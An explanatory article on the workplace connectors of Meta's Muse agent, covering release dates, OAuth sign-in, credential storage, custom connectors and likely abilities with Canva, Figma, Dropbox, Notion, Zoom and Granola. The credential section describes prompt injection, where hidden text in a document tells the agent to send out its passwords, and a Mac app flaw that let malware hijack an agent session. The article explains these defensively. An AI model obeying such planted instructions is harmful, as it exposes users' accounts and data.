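# Work-software connectors in Meta's Muse agent: Canva, Dropbox, Figma, QuickBooks, GitHub, Zoom, Asana, Klaviyo, Granola and Notion

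## What did Meta add to Muse, and when?

Muse is a personal AI agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. Adults can use it for tasks such as answering email, booking travel and shopping. On 29 September Meta announced Muse for Small Business, a set of business skills for the agent, along with connectors, which link Muse to software that people use at work. The release notes for version 10.0, which brought Muse to the iPad on 7 October, list ten of these connectors: Asana, Canva, Dropbox, Figma, GitHub, Granola, Klaviyo, Notion, QuickBooks and Zoom.

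A chatbot answers questions and looks things up, but an agent can also act for the user. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, gave the example of a colleague's email. A chatbot can help word a reply, while an agent can in theory receive the email, work out what the user would want to write back, and send it. An agent is an ordinary program that executes jobs, such as launching an application. It uses a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) to find the information it needs to finish a task without step-by-step instructions. Muse uses Meta's own language model, Muse Spark.

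*Introducing Muse*, Meta's launch post of 8 September, describes an agent that drafts a plan from a goal the user states in a message, then works through the steps, opening a browser and filling in forms where it has to. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and sends a message when something changes or a step needs approval. Meta's examples come from private life: getting more money for a used car, lowering a bill, and turning an Instagram recipe video into a grocery list. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026), Muse can also produce documents, web pages and small interactive tools such as a spending tracker.

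### Where Muse runs and what it costs

The user talks to Muse in what looks like a text-message thread. Muse works on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a larger physical server, in Meta's cloud. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, suggested thinking of it as a computer on Meta's servers that can control the user's email, calendar or health information on command. Meta calls this machine Muse Secure VM and gives each user a separate one. TechRepublic reported that it has a browser, a file system and a terminal (a window for typed commands), and the user can watch the browser while Muse uses it.

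Meta isolates each user's remote machine so that no other person's agent can reach it. The machine stores the user's data and the credentials for every service the user connects. Sentinel, a second system on the same machine, controls what Muse can send out. The user's phone or laptop mostly just displays what happens on the remote machine, so a long task continues when the user puts the phone away.

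At launch, people could use Muse through iPhone and Android apps, on the web, and in WhatsApp, where they can message it like any other contact. The iPad app, which requires iPadOS 18 or later, came "just weeks after the iPhone and Mac debuts" (Hardy, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI agent app comes to iPad*). Meta has also promised support for its AI glasses.

Muse became available in Canada on 18 September, ten days after it did in the United States, according to Blake (2026) in *You Can Now Download Meta’s Muse AI for iPad in Canada*.

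Muse has a free tier and two subscriptions, Power at $20 a month and Maximum at $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of people, and that subscriptions help cover the computing costs of heavy users. Blake describes the paid plans as offering "higher limits or additional access". Usage seems to be measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, since a new user with a referral code gets a billion extra. Muse itself has no ads.

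### What a connector is

A connector lets Muse read from an outside service, and sometimes act in it, after the user signs in to that service and grants access. For example, a shop owner might want to check last month's expenses for anything odd. If Muse is connected to the owner's accounting program, it can fetch the figures, and fetch them again next month, so the owner doesn't have to export a report and paste it into the chat.

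Read access is permission to view data, and write access is permission to create, change, send or delete something. For email, Meta lets users choose whether Muse can only read messages or also send them, and they can change that choice or disconnect the service later.

Muse can do a fair amount without a connector because it has a browser and can use a website roughly as a person would. A connector is usually more reliable because it provides data in a form meant for software and does not break when the website is redesigned. Users can also set up a custom connector for a service that Muse does not yet offer directly.

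Meta named few outside companies when it launched Muse. The main one was Stripe, a payments firm whose digital wallet, Link, lets Muse pay in online shops. Link generates a single-use card number, so the shop never receives the user's real one, and its purchase protections cover damaged or lost items and returns on eligible purchases. Meta listed two more services as coming soon: Shop Pay, another way to pay, and 1Password, a password manager that would let Muse use the user's existing logins. Beyond these, the launch post mentions types of services, mainly email, and Albergotti's summary adds calendars and health information.

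Email and calendars are work tools too, and Ortutay mentions setting up a new business among the long-term goals a user could give Muse. But the launch post includes no accounting program, design tool or project tracker; Meta added those three weeks later.

### The announcement of 29 September

Meta announced Muse for Small Business in *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026), which describes it as a personal AI agent that works in the background towards a small business's goals. The name can suggest a separate product, as can Bell's (2026) headline, *Meta now has a version of Muse just for small businesses*. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta gives small businesses an AI agent that knows their work*, and Foroudian (2026), in *Meta Muse for Small Business Automates Operations*, instead describe skills and connectors that Meta added to the existing personal agent. Their description is more detailed and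 probably right. If so, an owner who connects the firm's books connects them to the same kind of agent that plans dinner parties and finds cheaper phone bills.

Some of the new connectors link Muse to Meta's own services. A business owner can connect the analytics of an Instagram professional account, a Facebook Page and a Meta ad account, which gives Muse information about what the business sells, how it addresses the public and what customers ask.

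The other connectors link to outside companies, and press reports of them overlap but don't match. Pogorelec listed Canva, QuickBooks, Shopify, Slack and Stripe. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI for SMBs* (small and medium-sized businesses), listed the same five plus Figma, GitHub and Zoom. Both articles appeared on the day of the announcement and gave their lists as examples. Foroudian, writing on 8 October, gave the longest list, which included Asana, Box, Dropbox, Granola, HighLevel, Klaviyo and Notion but not GitHub. Together, the three lists contain fifteen outside services.

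Stripe appears in both September announcements, in different roles. At launch, Stripe's Link was a wallet for shoppers. The Stripe connector for small businesses is one of the tools, along with the shop software and the accounting program, that hold a firm's sales and customer records.

Most of Pogorelec's examples of what an owner might ask for draw on several sources at once. Muse could draft a growth plan from sales, campaigns and social media activity. It could review the finances for unusual expenses, or work out which advertisements and posts have done well before drafting the next campaign. It could also flag emails that need an answer and draft replies. Meta promised that Muse would not publish, send or spend anything without the user's approval. The company also said that more connectors and skills were coming.

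### The release notes of 7 October

Version 10.0 of the app followed eight days later. Blake wrote on 7 October that it had come out about twelve hours earlier, which puts the release on the night of 6 to 7 October in North America. Hall (2026) reprinted Apple's App Store release notes for the update in *Meta launches Muse for iPad following weeks as the top iPhone app*.

Meta lists four items. In the first, on growing a small business, Meta invites users to connect Asana, Canva, Dropbox, Figma, QuickBooks, GitHub, Klaviyo, Zoom and Meta ad accounts. The second is about finding new customers. The user gives Muse a business goal, and Muse plans marketing content, builds client pitches or sets up product pages, all subject to approval. The third, "More connectors", covers apps for everyday tasks, such as Granola and Notion. The fourth is the iPad app.

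The table sets the ten tools against the two dates.

| Tool | What people use it for | Who listed it in coverage of the 29 September announcement | Place in the 7 October release notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asana | Assigning and tracking tasks in a project | Foroudian | Small business |
| Canva | Making graphics, slides and social media posts from templates | Pogorelec, Hutchinson, Foroudian | Small business |
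| Dropbox | Storing and sharing files | Foroudian | Small business |
| Figma | Designing the screens of apps and websites | Hutchinson, Foroudian | Small business |
| QuickBooks | Bookkeeping, invoices and expenses | Pogorelec, Hutchinson, Foroudian | Small business |
| GitHub | Storing program code and reviewing changes to it | Hutchinson | Small business |
| Klaviyo | Sending marketing email and text messages to customers | Foroudian | Small business |
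| Zoom | Video meetings | Hutchinson, Foroudian | Small business |
| Granola | Taking notes on meetings with AI | Foroudian | Everyday tasks |
| Notion | Notes, shared documents and simple databases | Foroudian | Everyday tasks |

Five of the ten connectors (Canva, Figma, GitHub, QuickBooks and Zoom) can be firmly dated to 29 September, because articles from that day mention them. Those articles use the present tense. Pogorelec, for example, wrote that Muse "can also connect" to Canva and QuickBooks, which suggests the connectors were already working rather than planned for October. Hall introduced version 10.0 as an update that adds new connectors, and they may well have been new to readers of the App Store page.

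The evidence is thinner for Asana, Dropbox, Granola, Klaviyo and Notion. Foroudian places them in the September announcement but wrote a day after the release notes came out, and could have mixed up the two. That seems unlikely, because Foroudian's list includes Box and HighLevel, which are not in the notes, and leaves out GitHub, which is. Meta most likely announced all ten connectors on 29 September and used the October release notes to advertise them to people who already had the app.

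Five services from the September coverage are missing from the notes: Box (file storage), HighLevel (sales and marketing software), Shopify (online shops), Slack (workplace chat) and Stripe. Meta had not necessarily dropped them, because it introduced both lists of tools in the notes as examples, with "like", and ended the everyday list with "and more".

The distinction between business tools and everyday tools is also loose. Many companies rely on Notion, and Granola is made for taking notes in meetings. Foroudian lists both as business connectors. The notes don't indicate that Muse treats a connection to Notion differently from one to Asana, and the two headings look like a choice of presentation.

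### Devices, countries and plans

Meta announced the work connectors more than a week before Muse ran on an iPad, so they are not an iPad feature, even though the release notes came with the iPad app. Muse stores the credentials for a connected service on the user's virtual machine in Meta's cloud. The iPhone, Mac, web and iPad versions all connect to that same machine, so a user who links Dropbox on a phone should find it available on the tablet. Pogorelec's report mentions no restriction by device. *Meta's Muse Comes to iPad With Business App Connectors* (Levytam, 2026) describes a native tablet interface as the iPad's own addition in version 10.0.

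Muse was available in the United States and Canada when Meta announced the connectors, and Pogorelec lists only those two countries. The minimum age of 18, set at launch, applies to the whole agent.

Neither the release notes nor Pogorelec's report ties any of the ten connectors to a paid plan. Pogorelec says Muse for Small Business, like the consumer agent, is free for most uses, with subscriptions for people who want more. An owner on the free tier should be able to link QuickBooks, for example, but with a limit on how much Muse does with it. Blake's phrase "additional access" could also mean that some features are only for subscribers. The outside service may charge for its own subscription.

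Meta listed these ten connectors on 7 October and said more were coming. The selection in the app is therefore a better guide to what Muse links to today than the notes for version 10.0.

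## How does a user link a work account to Muse?

A user links a work account by choosing the service in Muse, signing in to it, and agreeing to what Muse may do there. The service then gives Muse a credential, so the user doesn't have to share a password with Muse. Cross (2026) reported in *Meta Muse for Small Business Links Shopify and Stripe* that connectors have their own section in the app and that each uses OAuth, the common standard for granting an app limited access to an account. Cross doesn't give a source for this, but it is plausible because many services already use OAuth to give outside software access. Sazabi, another company's AI agent, uses OAuth to connect to Granola, and Scalekit, which supplies connectors to software developers, uses it for QuickBooks.

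### Signing in and granting access

Suppose the owner of a small design firm wants Muse to find old contracts in Dropbox. The first step below comes from Cross's report. The other steps are inferred from how OAuth normally works.

1. The owner opens the connectors section in Muse and chooses Dropbox.
2. Muse sends the owner to a sign-in page on Dropbox's own website. The link to that page includes an identifier for Muse and a list of the permissions it wants. The owner types the password there, so only Dropbox receives it.
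3. Dropbox shows which app wants access and what it wants to do. Each permission on the list is a scope. One scope might cover reading files, and another changing them.
4. The owner agrees, and Dropbox sends the browser back to Muse with a short-lived code.
5. Muse exchanges the code for an access token, a long string of characters that stands in for the password. Muse's later requests carry this token, and Dropbox checks each time that it is still valid and covers the action.

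In step 4, Dropbox sends a code instead of the token because anything sent at this step passes through the owner's browser, where other software might read it. A stolen code is of little use because the app must also prove its identity to exchange the code for the token. Dropbox's servers then send the token directly to Meta's.

Access tokens usually expire, often within hours, so many services also issue a refresh token, which the app can use to get a new access token without making the user sign in again. Muse would need something like this to check a Dropbox folder every morning before the owner is awake.

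What an agent can do depends on the scopes. Replit, whose AI agent builds software, limits its Dropbox connector to reading files and their metadata (details such as names and dates). An agent with that access could find and summarise a contract but couldn't overwrite or delete it. Scalekit's QuickBooks connector can manage customers, invoices, bills and payments as well as reports. Muse may request broader or narrower access than either connector, so the owner should read the list in step 3 before agreeing.

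Cross writes that users control the scope of access for each application. This could mean that they can choose individual permissions, as they can with email, or only that they can accept or refuse each app's request as a whole. With OAuth, the app's developer usually decides which permissions to request, and the user accepts or refuses them all.

Tailscale, which makes software that joins a person's computers into a private network, has described how its own Muse connector works. The user signs in through an identity provider, the service that already handles their logins. They have to do this even if their phone is already signed in to Tailscale, because Muse joins the network as a separate machine. Tailscale is not one of the ten work connectors, and a private network is an unusual thing to link, but Dropbox and Asana probably require a separate sign-in too, since Muse runs on a remote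 computer that has never logged in to either.

Linking a service doesn't always give Muse access to everything in it. With Tailscale, Muse must ask the user before connecting to each computer for the first time, and the user can allow the connection once or permanently.

Meta's own Facebook, Instagram and Threads link differently, through Accounts Center, the company's shared settings page for its apps, according to Dominguez's *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1. Here's the Operating Manual Nobody Wrote* (2026).

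### Where Meta keeps the credentials

Meta stores the token on the user's virtual machine, in an area the agent can't open. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta's technical post of 8 September, describes the machine as two separate security zones. The agent works in one of them, called the runtime cell, along with the user's files and any programs it runs. Security services run outside the cell. According to *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026), the credential store is also outside the cell.

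Linux, the machine's operating system, enforces the separation. The agent can have full administrator rights inside the cell, but outside it has only the limited privileges of an ordinary user. Meta has also denied programs in the cell the Linux permission to inspect other programs' memory, which might contain a password or token.

Columbus explains that Sentinel, the system that controls Muse's outward actions, adds the token to the agent's requests as they leave the machine, so the agent never holds it. To look for a contract in Dropbox, for example, the agent prepares a request without the real token. Sentinel checks the request and adds the token, and Dropbox sends the search results back to the agent.

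Meta chose this arrangement because of prompt injection. An agent that reads a firm's documents will eventually read one written by a stranger, which could contain hidden text telling the agent to send out every password it has. Meta designed Muse on the assumption that such an attack will sometimes succeed, so the agent has no passwords or tokens to send.

Dominguez quotes Alexandr Wang as saying that Muse "never sees your actual passwords or payment details." This is easy to believe with OAuth, because the user gives the password to Dropbox and Meta never receives it. Other kinds of login rely more on Meta's safeguards. If a user supplies a secret directly, Meta's systems receive it, and the claim is only that they keep it from the agent. Dent (2026) reported in *1Password will let you hand your data security over* that 1Password, which Meta had listed at launch as coming soon, opened its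 password manager to AI agents, including Muse, on 22 October. This gives users another place to keep website passwords that Muse needs.

An agent with access to email could also get into accounts the user never linked, by requesting a password reset and reading the reset email. Dominguez reports that Meta's email connector removes one-time codes, password-reset links and login links from messages before the agent sees them.

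These measures protect the credential more than the data it gives access to. A manipulated agent could still request a confidential file from Dropbox, and Sentinel would have to catch the attempt. The measures also limit what the agent can see, but the credentials remain on Meta's servers. Columbus reports that Meta plans a "Confidential VM" later in 2026 to restrict the company's own access to user data.

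Another weak point is the app through which the user gives Muse instructions. On 21 September the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. Malware already running on the Mac could redirect the app's dictation traffic and capture the token that controls the agent. In a demonstration, Wardle used a hijacked Muse session to find the location of a linked iPhone. The flaw did not break the protections in the cloud, and Meta fixed it within a day. But an attacker who can give Muse instructions may not need to steal the Dropbox token, because Muse can use it for them.

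### How a connector is built

A built-in connector combines a link to a service's API with written instructions for the agent. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other software, such as "list the files in this folder". Sheasha writes that Meta worked with each provider on the API and wrote the instructions, which Meta calls skills, to help Muse make the best use of the service. A skill for an accounting program might explain which report to fetch when the user asks about unpaid bills.

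Dominguez lists eleven outside services that Muse could connect to at launch. They included Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Outlook, which people use at work, but most of the others were for health, leisure or personal finance. By 30 September, the day after Meta announced the work connectors, Tailscale counted dozens of services.

On 18 September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that outside developers could build connectors too. The post read, in part, "You bring the API -- Muse brings the agent, the browser". According to *Meta expands Muse agent connections, launches Muse for Mac* (Hutchinson, 2026), a company applies to link its app to Muse, and Meta may then list the app in the Muse directory, where users can connect their accounts.

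The developer therefore mainly contributes a working API. On Meta's developer page, Dominguez found a button for submitting a connector, a three-step review by Meta, and payments through Stripe's Link. Meta had not published a software development kit (a package of ready-made code for developers) or said whether it would charge a fee or take a share of sales. Dominguez was writing four days after the programme opened, so Meta may since have provided some of these missing details.

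It's hard to tell how strict Meta's review is. Other companies have published more about theirs. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives developers a checklist, a set of requirements and the criteria its reviewers use. Microsoft requires a signed legal agreement before it lists a connector of this kind for its Copilot assistant. The developer must also label each tool as read-only or not, use OAuth where users have to sign in, and provide clear instructions. Microsoft then reviews the connector for quality, usefulness and safety. Similar labels in Muse would help users tell a connector that only reads invoices from one that can send them.

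Meta announced the work connectors only eleven days after it opened the programme. It had probably arranged most of them with the companies beforehand, as it did with the launch connectors, so the ten tools are weak evidence of how outside submissions fare.

### Does Muse use MCP?

Both Anthropic and Microsoft ask developers for a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. Anthropic, which created MCP, describes it as an open standard that lets AI applications connect to tools and data sources. The server presents a service's tools in a standard form, so a company can build it once and use it with many agents.

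Muse seems to rely on ordinary APIs instead of MCP. Bland, a company that provides AI phone calls, has published a guide to connecting its service to Muse that names three methods: built-in connectors, API credentials that the user supplies, and the browser on Muse's virtual machine. Bland has an MCP server, but its guide has Muse use the API because Meta doesn't list MCP among the options. Zuckerberg's request for an API also suggests that Muse relies on APIs. Meta could still be using MCP inside some of the built-in connectors, where users wouldn't notice the difference.

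Meta does support MCP in the opposite direction, letting outside agents reach Meta's products. In its documentation for those connections, Meta recommends granting only read access unless the agent needs to make changes. It warns that malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads can lead it to use any permission it has. The same advice makes sense for an owner connecting QuickBooks to Muse.

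### Custom connectors

If Muse has no connector for a service, it can write one. Sheasha says this works for services that have an API or a command-line interface, which lets people control a program by typing commands. The user supplies the credentials.

In Bland's guide, for example, the user asks Muse to connect Bland, copies an API key from Bland's website, and enters it in what the guide calls a secure credential prompt. An API key is a string of characters that identifies the account to the service, much like an access token. The user can then ask Muse to make a phone call.

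The guide also describes an alternative for people without a Bland account. Muse starts the sign-up and shows the user a link and a short code. The user opens the link, creates an account and approves the request, and Muse then collects the new key. Bland is unsure that every version of Muse can do this, and recommends the first method if it can't. The alternative also seems to conflict with Meta's rule that the agent never holds a real credential, because Muse has to retrieve and save the key. Meta may have a way to intercept the key before the agent sees it, but Bland's guide doesn't mention one.

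A custom connector needs more care than a listed one because Meta and the provider have not worked on it together, and Muse writes the code from whatever documentation the service offers. A user who connects with an API key also doesn't see the OAuth page that lists the permissions the app requests. Some services let users restrict a key when they create it, but others issue keys that give almost full access to the account, and keys often have no expiry date.

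Columbus adds that when an employee gives Muse an API key, no OAuth grant exists, so a company that monitors only OAuth grants won't see the connection. Its security staff would have to check the connected service's records of new keys and account activity.

### Disconnecting an account

Meta promised in its launch statement that users can disconnect an app at any time (quoted in The National, 2026). Disconnecting an app in Muse should immediately stop new requests to the service, because Sentinel no longer has a token to add. If the user disconnects QuickBooks, for example, a weekly check of the firm's expenses would fail or run without the QuickBooks figures. Disconnecting doesn't undo anything Muse has already done in the account, and Meta's retention rules determine what happens to data Muse has already fetched.

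Disconnecting an account in Muse may also leave the permission in place on the connected service. OAuth lets an app tell a service to cancel a token, but not every app does this, and it isn't clear whether Muse does. A user who wants to be certain should also revoke access through the service itself. Dropbox, like most services that use OAuth, lists connected apps in its account settings. Once the user removes Muse there, Dropbox should refuse the token even if a copy still exists somewhere. Changing the Dropbox password is less reliable, because the token works independently of the password.

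To cut off a custom connector, the user deletes its API key in the service's settings. This also cuts off any other software that uses the same key, so a separate key for Muse is better. Meta advises people who connect outside agents to its own products to review the connections every few months and revoke any they no longer use.

### What linking doesn't give Muse

Columbus notes that Muse works within the permissions of the person who connected it. If a bookkeeper's QuickBooks login can't open the payroll, Muse can't open it through that login either. The owner's login probably can, so Muse may be able to open the payroll through that one if the scopes allow it. A firm could therefore keep Muse away from certain records by connecting it through an account with fewer rights.

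The service can also refuse the link. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site within two weeks of the launch, citing data security, according to Dominguez. That dispute was about the browser, but a connector depends even more on the provider's cooperation, since it can stop accepting an app's tokens at any time.

An employee may not be able to link a company account to Muse without permission. UT Austin's *Apps and Connectors*, a guide to linking services to ChatGPT and Claude, warns that some connectors need an administrator's approval or are unavailable under an organisation's settings. *AI Connectors*, from Harvard's IT department (HUIT), tells staff to use only approved connectors for Harvard work. Neither page covers Muse, but many work services let administrators block outside apps. An employee who chooses the firm's Dropbox in Muse might therefore reach the sign-in page and find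 that someone else has to approve the request.

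## What can Muse do with design, file, meeting and note tools?

Muse can use a person's Canva templates and brand material to make a design that the person can edit. This is the most specific public claim about any of the six connectors in this group. Meta's October release notes only name the other five, Figma, Dropbox, Notion, Zoom and Granola, so the best guide to what Muse can do with them is what each service lets other software do.

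That guide is imperfect, because Meta may have used only some of the functions a service offers. Foroudian describes the business connectors as a way to pull in data from other platforms, which suggests that Muse can at least read from most of them, though it is less certain that Muse can write to them.

Independent tests are scarce. *muse-connectors-zen*, an unofficial Japanese catalogue compiled by dgtlchika, lists 232 services that people can link to Muse. It labels only 11 as services that dgtlchika has used successfully in everyday work. The rest are connections that dgtlchika got running but hasn't used in earnest, checked only in part, or listed from official information. The catalogue is therefore better evidence of how many services Muse can connect to than of how well it works with any one of them.

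Scopes and the user's own rights in each service also limit what Muse can change. According to Axios, Meta also lets users set finer permissions within a service, or limit a permission to one task or a period of time. For example, an owner might let Muse read a folder for only an afternoon.

### Canva

Canva, the online program for making graphics and slides, had more than 265 million users in April, according to Fortune (2026). A business can save its logos, colours and fonts there as a Brand Kit and reuse its layouts as templates.

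Canva's chief product officer, Cameron Adams, said in a statement reported by Pogorelec that connecting Canva to Muse brings the user's existing work, context and brand into the conversation. Adams said the user's favourite templates and tools are available there, and that the result is "on-brand, editable and ready to share". Adams's examples were launching a side business and polishing a presentation.

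This is a supplier's description of its own product, and Adams made much the same case in May, when Canva announced its connection to Google's Gemini. It also doesn't specify which functions Muse has. But the claim about editing is easy to believe, because Canva's public interface for agents works that way. GeekRadar's *Canva opens its design tools to more AI assistants* (2026) explains that an assistant using Canva's MCP server can return a design that opens in Canva, instead of a flat image that someone would have to rebuild. If Muse gets the date on a poster wrong, the user should be able to retype it in Canva.

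Canva's connections to other assistants show what else is possible. TechDefused's *Canva adds on-brand design generation inside Claude* lists generating, editing and resizing designs, filling in templates, and searching or summarising the user's existing content. Claude can also export finished graphics, according to Meetingnotes' *Our 21 Favorite Claude Connectors in 2026*, which suggests asking it for a week of social media posts in the company's style. A Canva press release from February, carried by SpaceDaily, describes a presentation builder that orders the argument before applying the brand's look. Muse probably has some of these functions, since Adams mentioned templates and tools, but it may not have them all.

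The user's subscription and their rights to a particular design both limit what an assistant can do in Canva. In GeekRadar's example, a concert's starting time has changed, so its poster needs correcting. An assistant can correct the original file for a designer with editing rights, but not for a promoter who has only a viewing link. A better plan wouldn't help the promoter, because a subscription doesn't grant rights to someone else's design.

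GeekRadar reports that Canva reserves resizing, Brand Kits and automatic filling of brand templates for its Pro plan and above. GeekRadar was describing Canva's MCP server, but the same limits probably apply through Muse. An owner on Canva's free plan might get an editable design from Muse, but without the stored brand material that Adams emphasised.

Canva also offers service accounts, which belong to a piece of software instead of a person. They suit companies that are building their own products. For example, a ticketing company could use one to make a picture for every concert it lists, without asking each venue to sign in to Canva. These accounts are for eligible Business, Teams and Nonprofit customers, and the team pays for what the software uses. Someone who links Canva to Muse would normally use a personal login.

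The Design Tools' *Canva’s Agent-Ready Design Shift* (2026) argues that editable files don't settle who is responsible for design decisions. Suppose Muse picks a layout that the firm's designer rejected last year. The owner can change it, but only if they know about the earlier decision, and a design in the right colours and fonts may look as if the designer had already approved it.

Canva has its own agents too. Fortune reports that Canva AI 2.0, launched in April, can draw on Gmail, Slack and Zoom to make new content. Someone who wants to turn a Zoom call into slides may not need Muse. Muse is more useful when the slides also need information from elsewhere, such as last quarter's sales from an accounting program.

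### Figma

Neither the release notes nor Foroudian describes what Muse does in Figma, which teams use to design app and website screens, so the abilities below are those of Figma's connection to Claude.

Reading a design is useful mainly because it helps an agent write matching code. Anthropic describes the Figma connector in its directory as a way to create better code with context from Figma. A picture of a web page shows a blue button, but the Figma file also holds the button's exact shade, size and spacing, so an agent that can read the file doesn't have to guess them. Muse can already produce web pages, so it could plausibly build a working home page for a shop from a designer's plan.

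An agent can also review designs. Meetingnotes describes Claude checking Figma files in seconds for problems that would take a designer hours to find. The designer still has to decide which ones to fix, because an inconsistency between two buttons may be a mistake or may be deliberate for a reason that isn't in the file.

For creating content in Figma, Anthropic's *Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude* gives the example of turning ideas into diagrams. An owner might describe how a customer places an order and get a flow chart. This is much more limited than redesigning an existing screen, and Muse may not be able to do either. Muse might use its browser for a Figma function that the connector lacks, but moving shapes around a canvas that way would probably be slower than sending the change directly.

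It isn't clear which Figma plans the Muse connector supports. Figma sells different kinds of seat, and a person who can only view a file shouldn't expect Muse to edit it.

Canva is likely to be more useful than Figma for most small businesses. An owner can send out a Canva poster as soon as it looks right, but a person or an agent usually still has to build what a Figma design shows.

### Dropbox

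Muse is most likely to use Dropbox, the file storage service, to find and read documents, for example to look up the notice period in an old contract. This is an inference from what other software can do with Dropbox, since Meta's release notes only name the connector.

Microsoft publishes unusually exact limits for its own Dropbox connector, which supplies files to its Copilot assistant. The connector covers private, shared and team folders, and shows people only files they have permission to open in Dropbox. It leaves out comments and replies, documents written in Dropbox Paper (Dropbox's editor), and Google documents kept in Dropbox.

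These gaps can cause errors that a user can't detect from the agent's answer. For example, if a client and a supplier agreed on a lower price in the comments beside a contract, an agent that reads the file but not the comments would report the old price. Muse's gaps may be different, because it may search Dropbox when the user asks, whereas Microsoft's connector indexes files in advance. A sensible first test is to ask Muse about a document whose comments change its meaning.

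Dropbox's API has long let outside apps upload, move, share and delete files if the user grants those rights. Meta may have built some, all or none of these functions into Muse. If Muse can upload, it could save a finished report in the client's folder. It could also download a document to the virtual machine, revise it and upload the new version. But if a colleague edited the original in the meantime, the firm would have two versions to reconcile.

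Microsoft's Dropbox connector works only with files in team folders and team members' folders, so it appears to require a team account. Muse is a personal agent, so it may well accept an ordinary account, which many sole traders have.

### Notion

Notion combines documents, a company knowledge base and project tracking in one workspace, and Notion's *The AI workspace that works for you* also advertises its own agents and AI meeting notes. Of the five tools without a published account of what Muse does with them, Notion has the strongest case for Muse writing to it as well as reading from it. Its public MCP server lets an agent create, edit, search and organise content, as Anthropic notes in its directory. Most Notion pages are text, which a language model can produce without handling a layout.

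So Muse could probably answer a question from the firm's notes, add a page about a new client, or sort loose notes into a database. A Notion database is a table in which each row is also a page, so a client list can hold both a phone number and the full history of a project.

How much of a Notion workspace Muse can reach depends on how Meta built the connector. In one method, described in Applied Labs' setup guide for a different AI product, the user selects particular pages or databases during sign-in. Separate settings control permission to change content, handle comments and see other users' details, and none of these permissions can exceed the user's own rights in Notion. Anthropic describes a similar restriction for a shared Claude connection that an organisation sets up, where the agent can't reach anything until someone shares it.

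The other method is Notion's MCP server. According to Optimizely's *Notion remote MCP connector*, an administrator who links that server to Optimizely's agent gets all the functions, while other users get only those their accounts can use. Muse seems to rely on ordinary APIs, so it probably uses the page-picking method instead.

If so, Muse's answers depend on which pages the user shares. Muse might report that the firm has no refund policy when the policy is on a page nobody shared with it. Applied Labs advises users to check, after linking, that the agent can open a page they selected and can't open one they left out. A Muse user could run the same test in a minute or two.

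It is uncertain which Notion plans Muse accepts, but the account's role clearly matters. If a freelancer has read-only access to a client's project page, Muse can probably summarise the page for them but not edit it.

### Zoom

Meta lists Zoom, the video meeting service, as a connector but doesn't say in the release notes whether Muse reads recordings, schedules meetings or does both. Zoom's API has long let approved apps do both, including fetching the automatic transcript of a recorded call, so a user might reasonably look for these abilities in Muse. Meta doesn't mention in the notes whether Muse can join and take part in live calls, which would be a much larger step.

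Muse can't use the Zoom connector to reach a recording saved on someone's computer. Zoom has traditionally offered cloud recording only to paying customers, while people with free accounts save recordings to their own computers. They could put the file in Dropbox, if Muse can read that format, or give it to Muse directly.

The person who asks also needs access to the recording. The host normally controls the recording in Zoom, so Muse may have nothing to read when a supplier asks about a client's meeting they attended.

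### Granola, and how its notes differ from a recording

Granola, an AI note-taking app, transcribes the audio on the user's device and expands the few words the user types during the conversation into fuller notes. It doesn't have to join the call as a participant, so it can work with Zoom and other meeting services.

There is as little evidence about Muse's Granola connector as about its Zoom connector. Muse most likely reads finished notes from Granola. Writing to Granola would be less useful, since the user can ask Muse to put its own summary in an email or a Notion page.

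A Zoom transcript is meant to record everything people said, in order, while Granola's notes are a selection made partly by the user and partly by a language model. When Muse answers from the notes, it is summarising a summary. If the notes leave out a client's doubts about the delivery date, Muse can't recover them from the notes alone.

The selection also makes the notes useful, because it shows Muse what mattered to the user. A client may suggest three budgets in an hour and settle on one at the end. The transcript contains all three, so Muse has to work out which one the client agreed to. The user was there and probably typed only the final figure.

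The transcript of an hour-long meeting would use little of the token allowance on Muse's Power plan. At 150 words a minute, an hour of talk comes to about 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens. The plan allows about 500 million tokens a week, according to Foroudian. Rereading the transcript a hundred times during a task would use 1.2 million tokens, about a quarter of one per cent of the weekly allowance.

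Automatic transcripts get names and numbers wrong, but Zoom can usually identify who was speaking because each participant connects to the call separately. Granola captures the call's audio on one person's device and may be less able to distinguish remote speakers, which matters when someone needs to know which side promised to do something. A Zoom recording also lets a person replay a disputed sentence, whereas Granola normally keeps the text but not the audio.

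A user who has both Granola and Zoom could ask Muse to take the decisions from the Granola notes and check the exact wording against the Zoom transcript. This check is worth doing for a call about price or contract terms, but the notes alone are enough for a casual catch-up.

### Muse's own plans

The user's Muse plan, which is separate from any Canva or Zoom subscription, limits how much work the agent can do. According to Foroudian, the Maximum plan includes about 3 billion tokens a week, six times as many as the Power plan. Long jobs with many drafts are more likely to reach a limit than short questions about a file.

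Foroudian adds that Muse has no shared team licence, so each person in a small firm typically needs a separate subscription for full access. Two partners would each link their own Notion login to their own Muse. They could still work on the same Notion page, but neither agent would have access to what the other partner had discussed with Muse unless someone wrote it on that page.

Foroudian also says the business features are in limited testing and that paid features may vary by region or account. Other coverage describes the business features as generally available in the United States and Canada. A user who can't find one of the six connectors may not have access to it yet.

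### An illustration: from a client call to a draft pitch

This invented example assumes that Muse has the Zoom and Notion abilities that are likely but not confirmed. A two-person branding studio has a Zoom call with a bakery that wants to sell to cafés. One partner asks Muse to write up what the studio and the bakery agreed and draft a pitch.

| Step | What Muse reads | What Muse writes | What the step requires |
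|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what happened on the call | The transcript in Zoom | Nothing | A recording on Zoom's servers that the partner can open |
| Record the decisions | The bakery's existing page in Notion | A new Notion page with the budget, deadline and next tasks | Permission to add pages in that part of Notion |
| Draft the pitch | The new Notion page, and the studio's template and Brand Kit in Canva | A new presentation in Canva | A Canva plan that includes Brand Kits |
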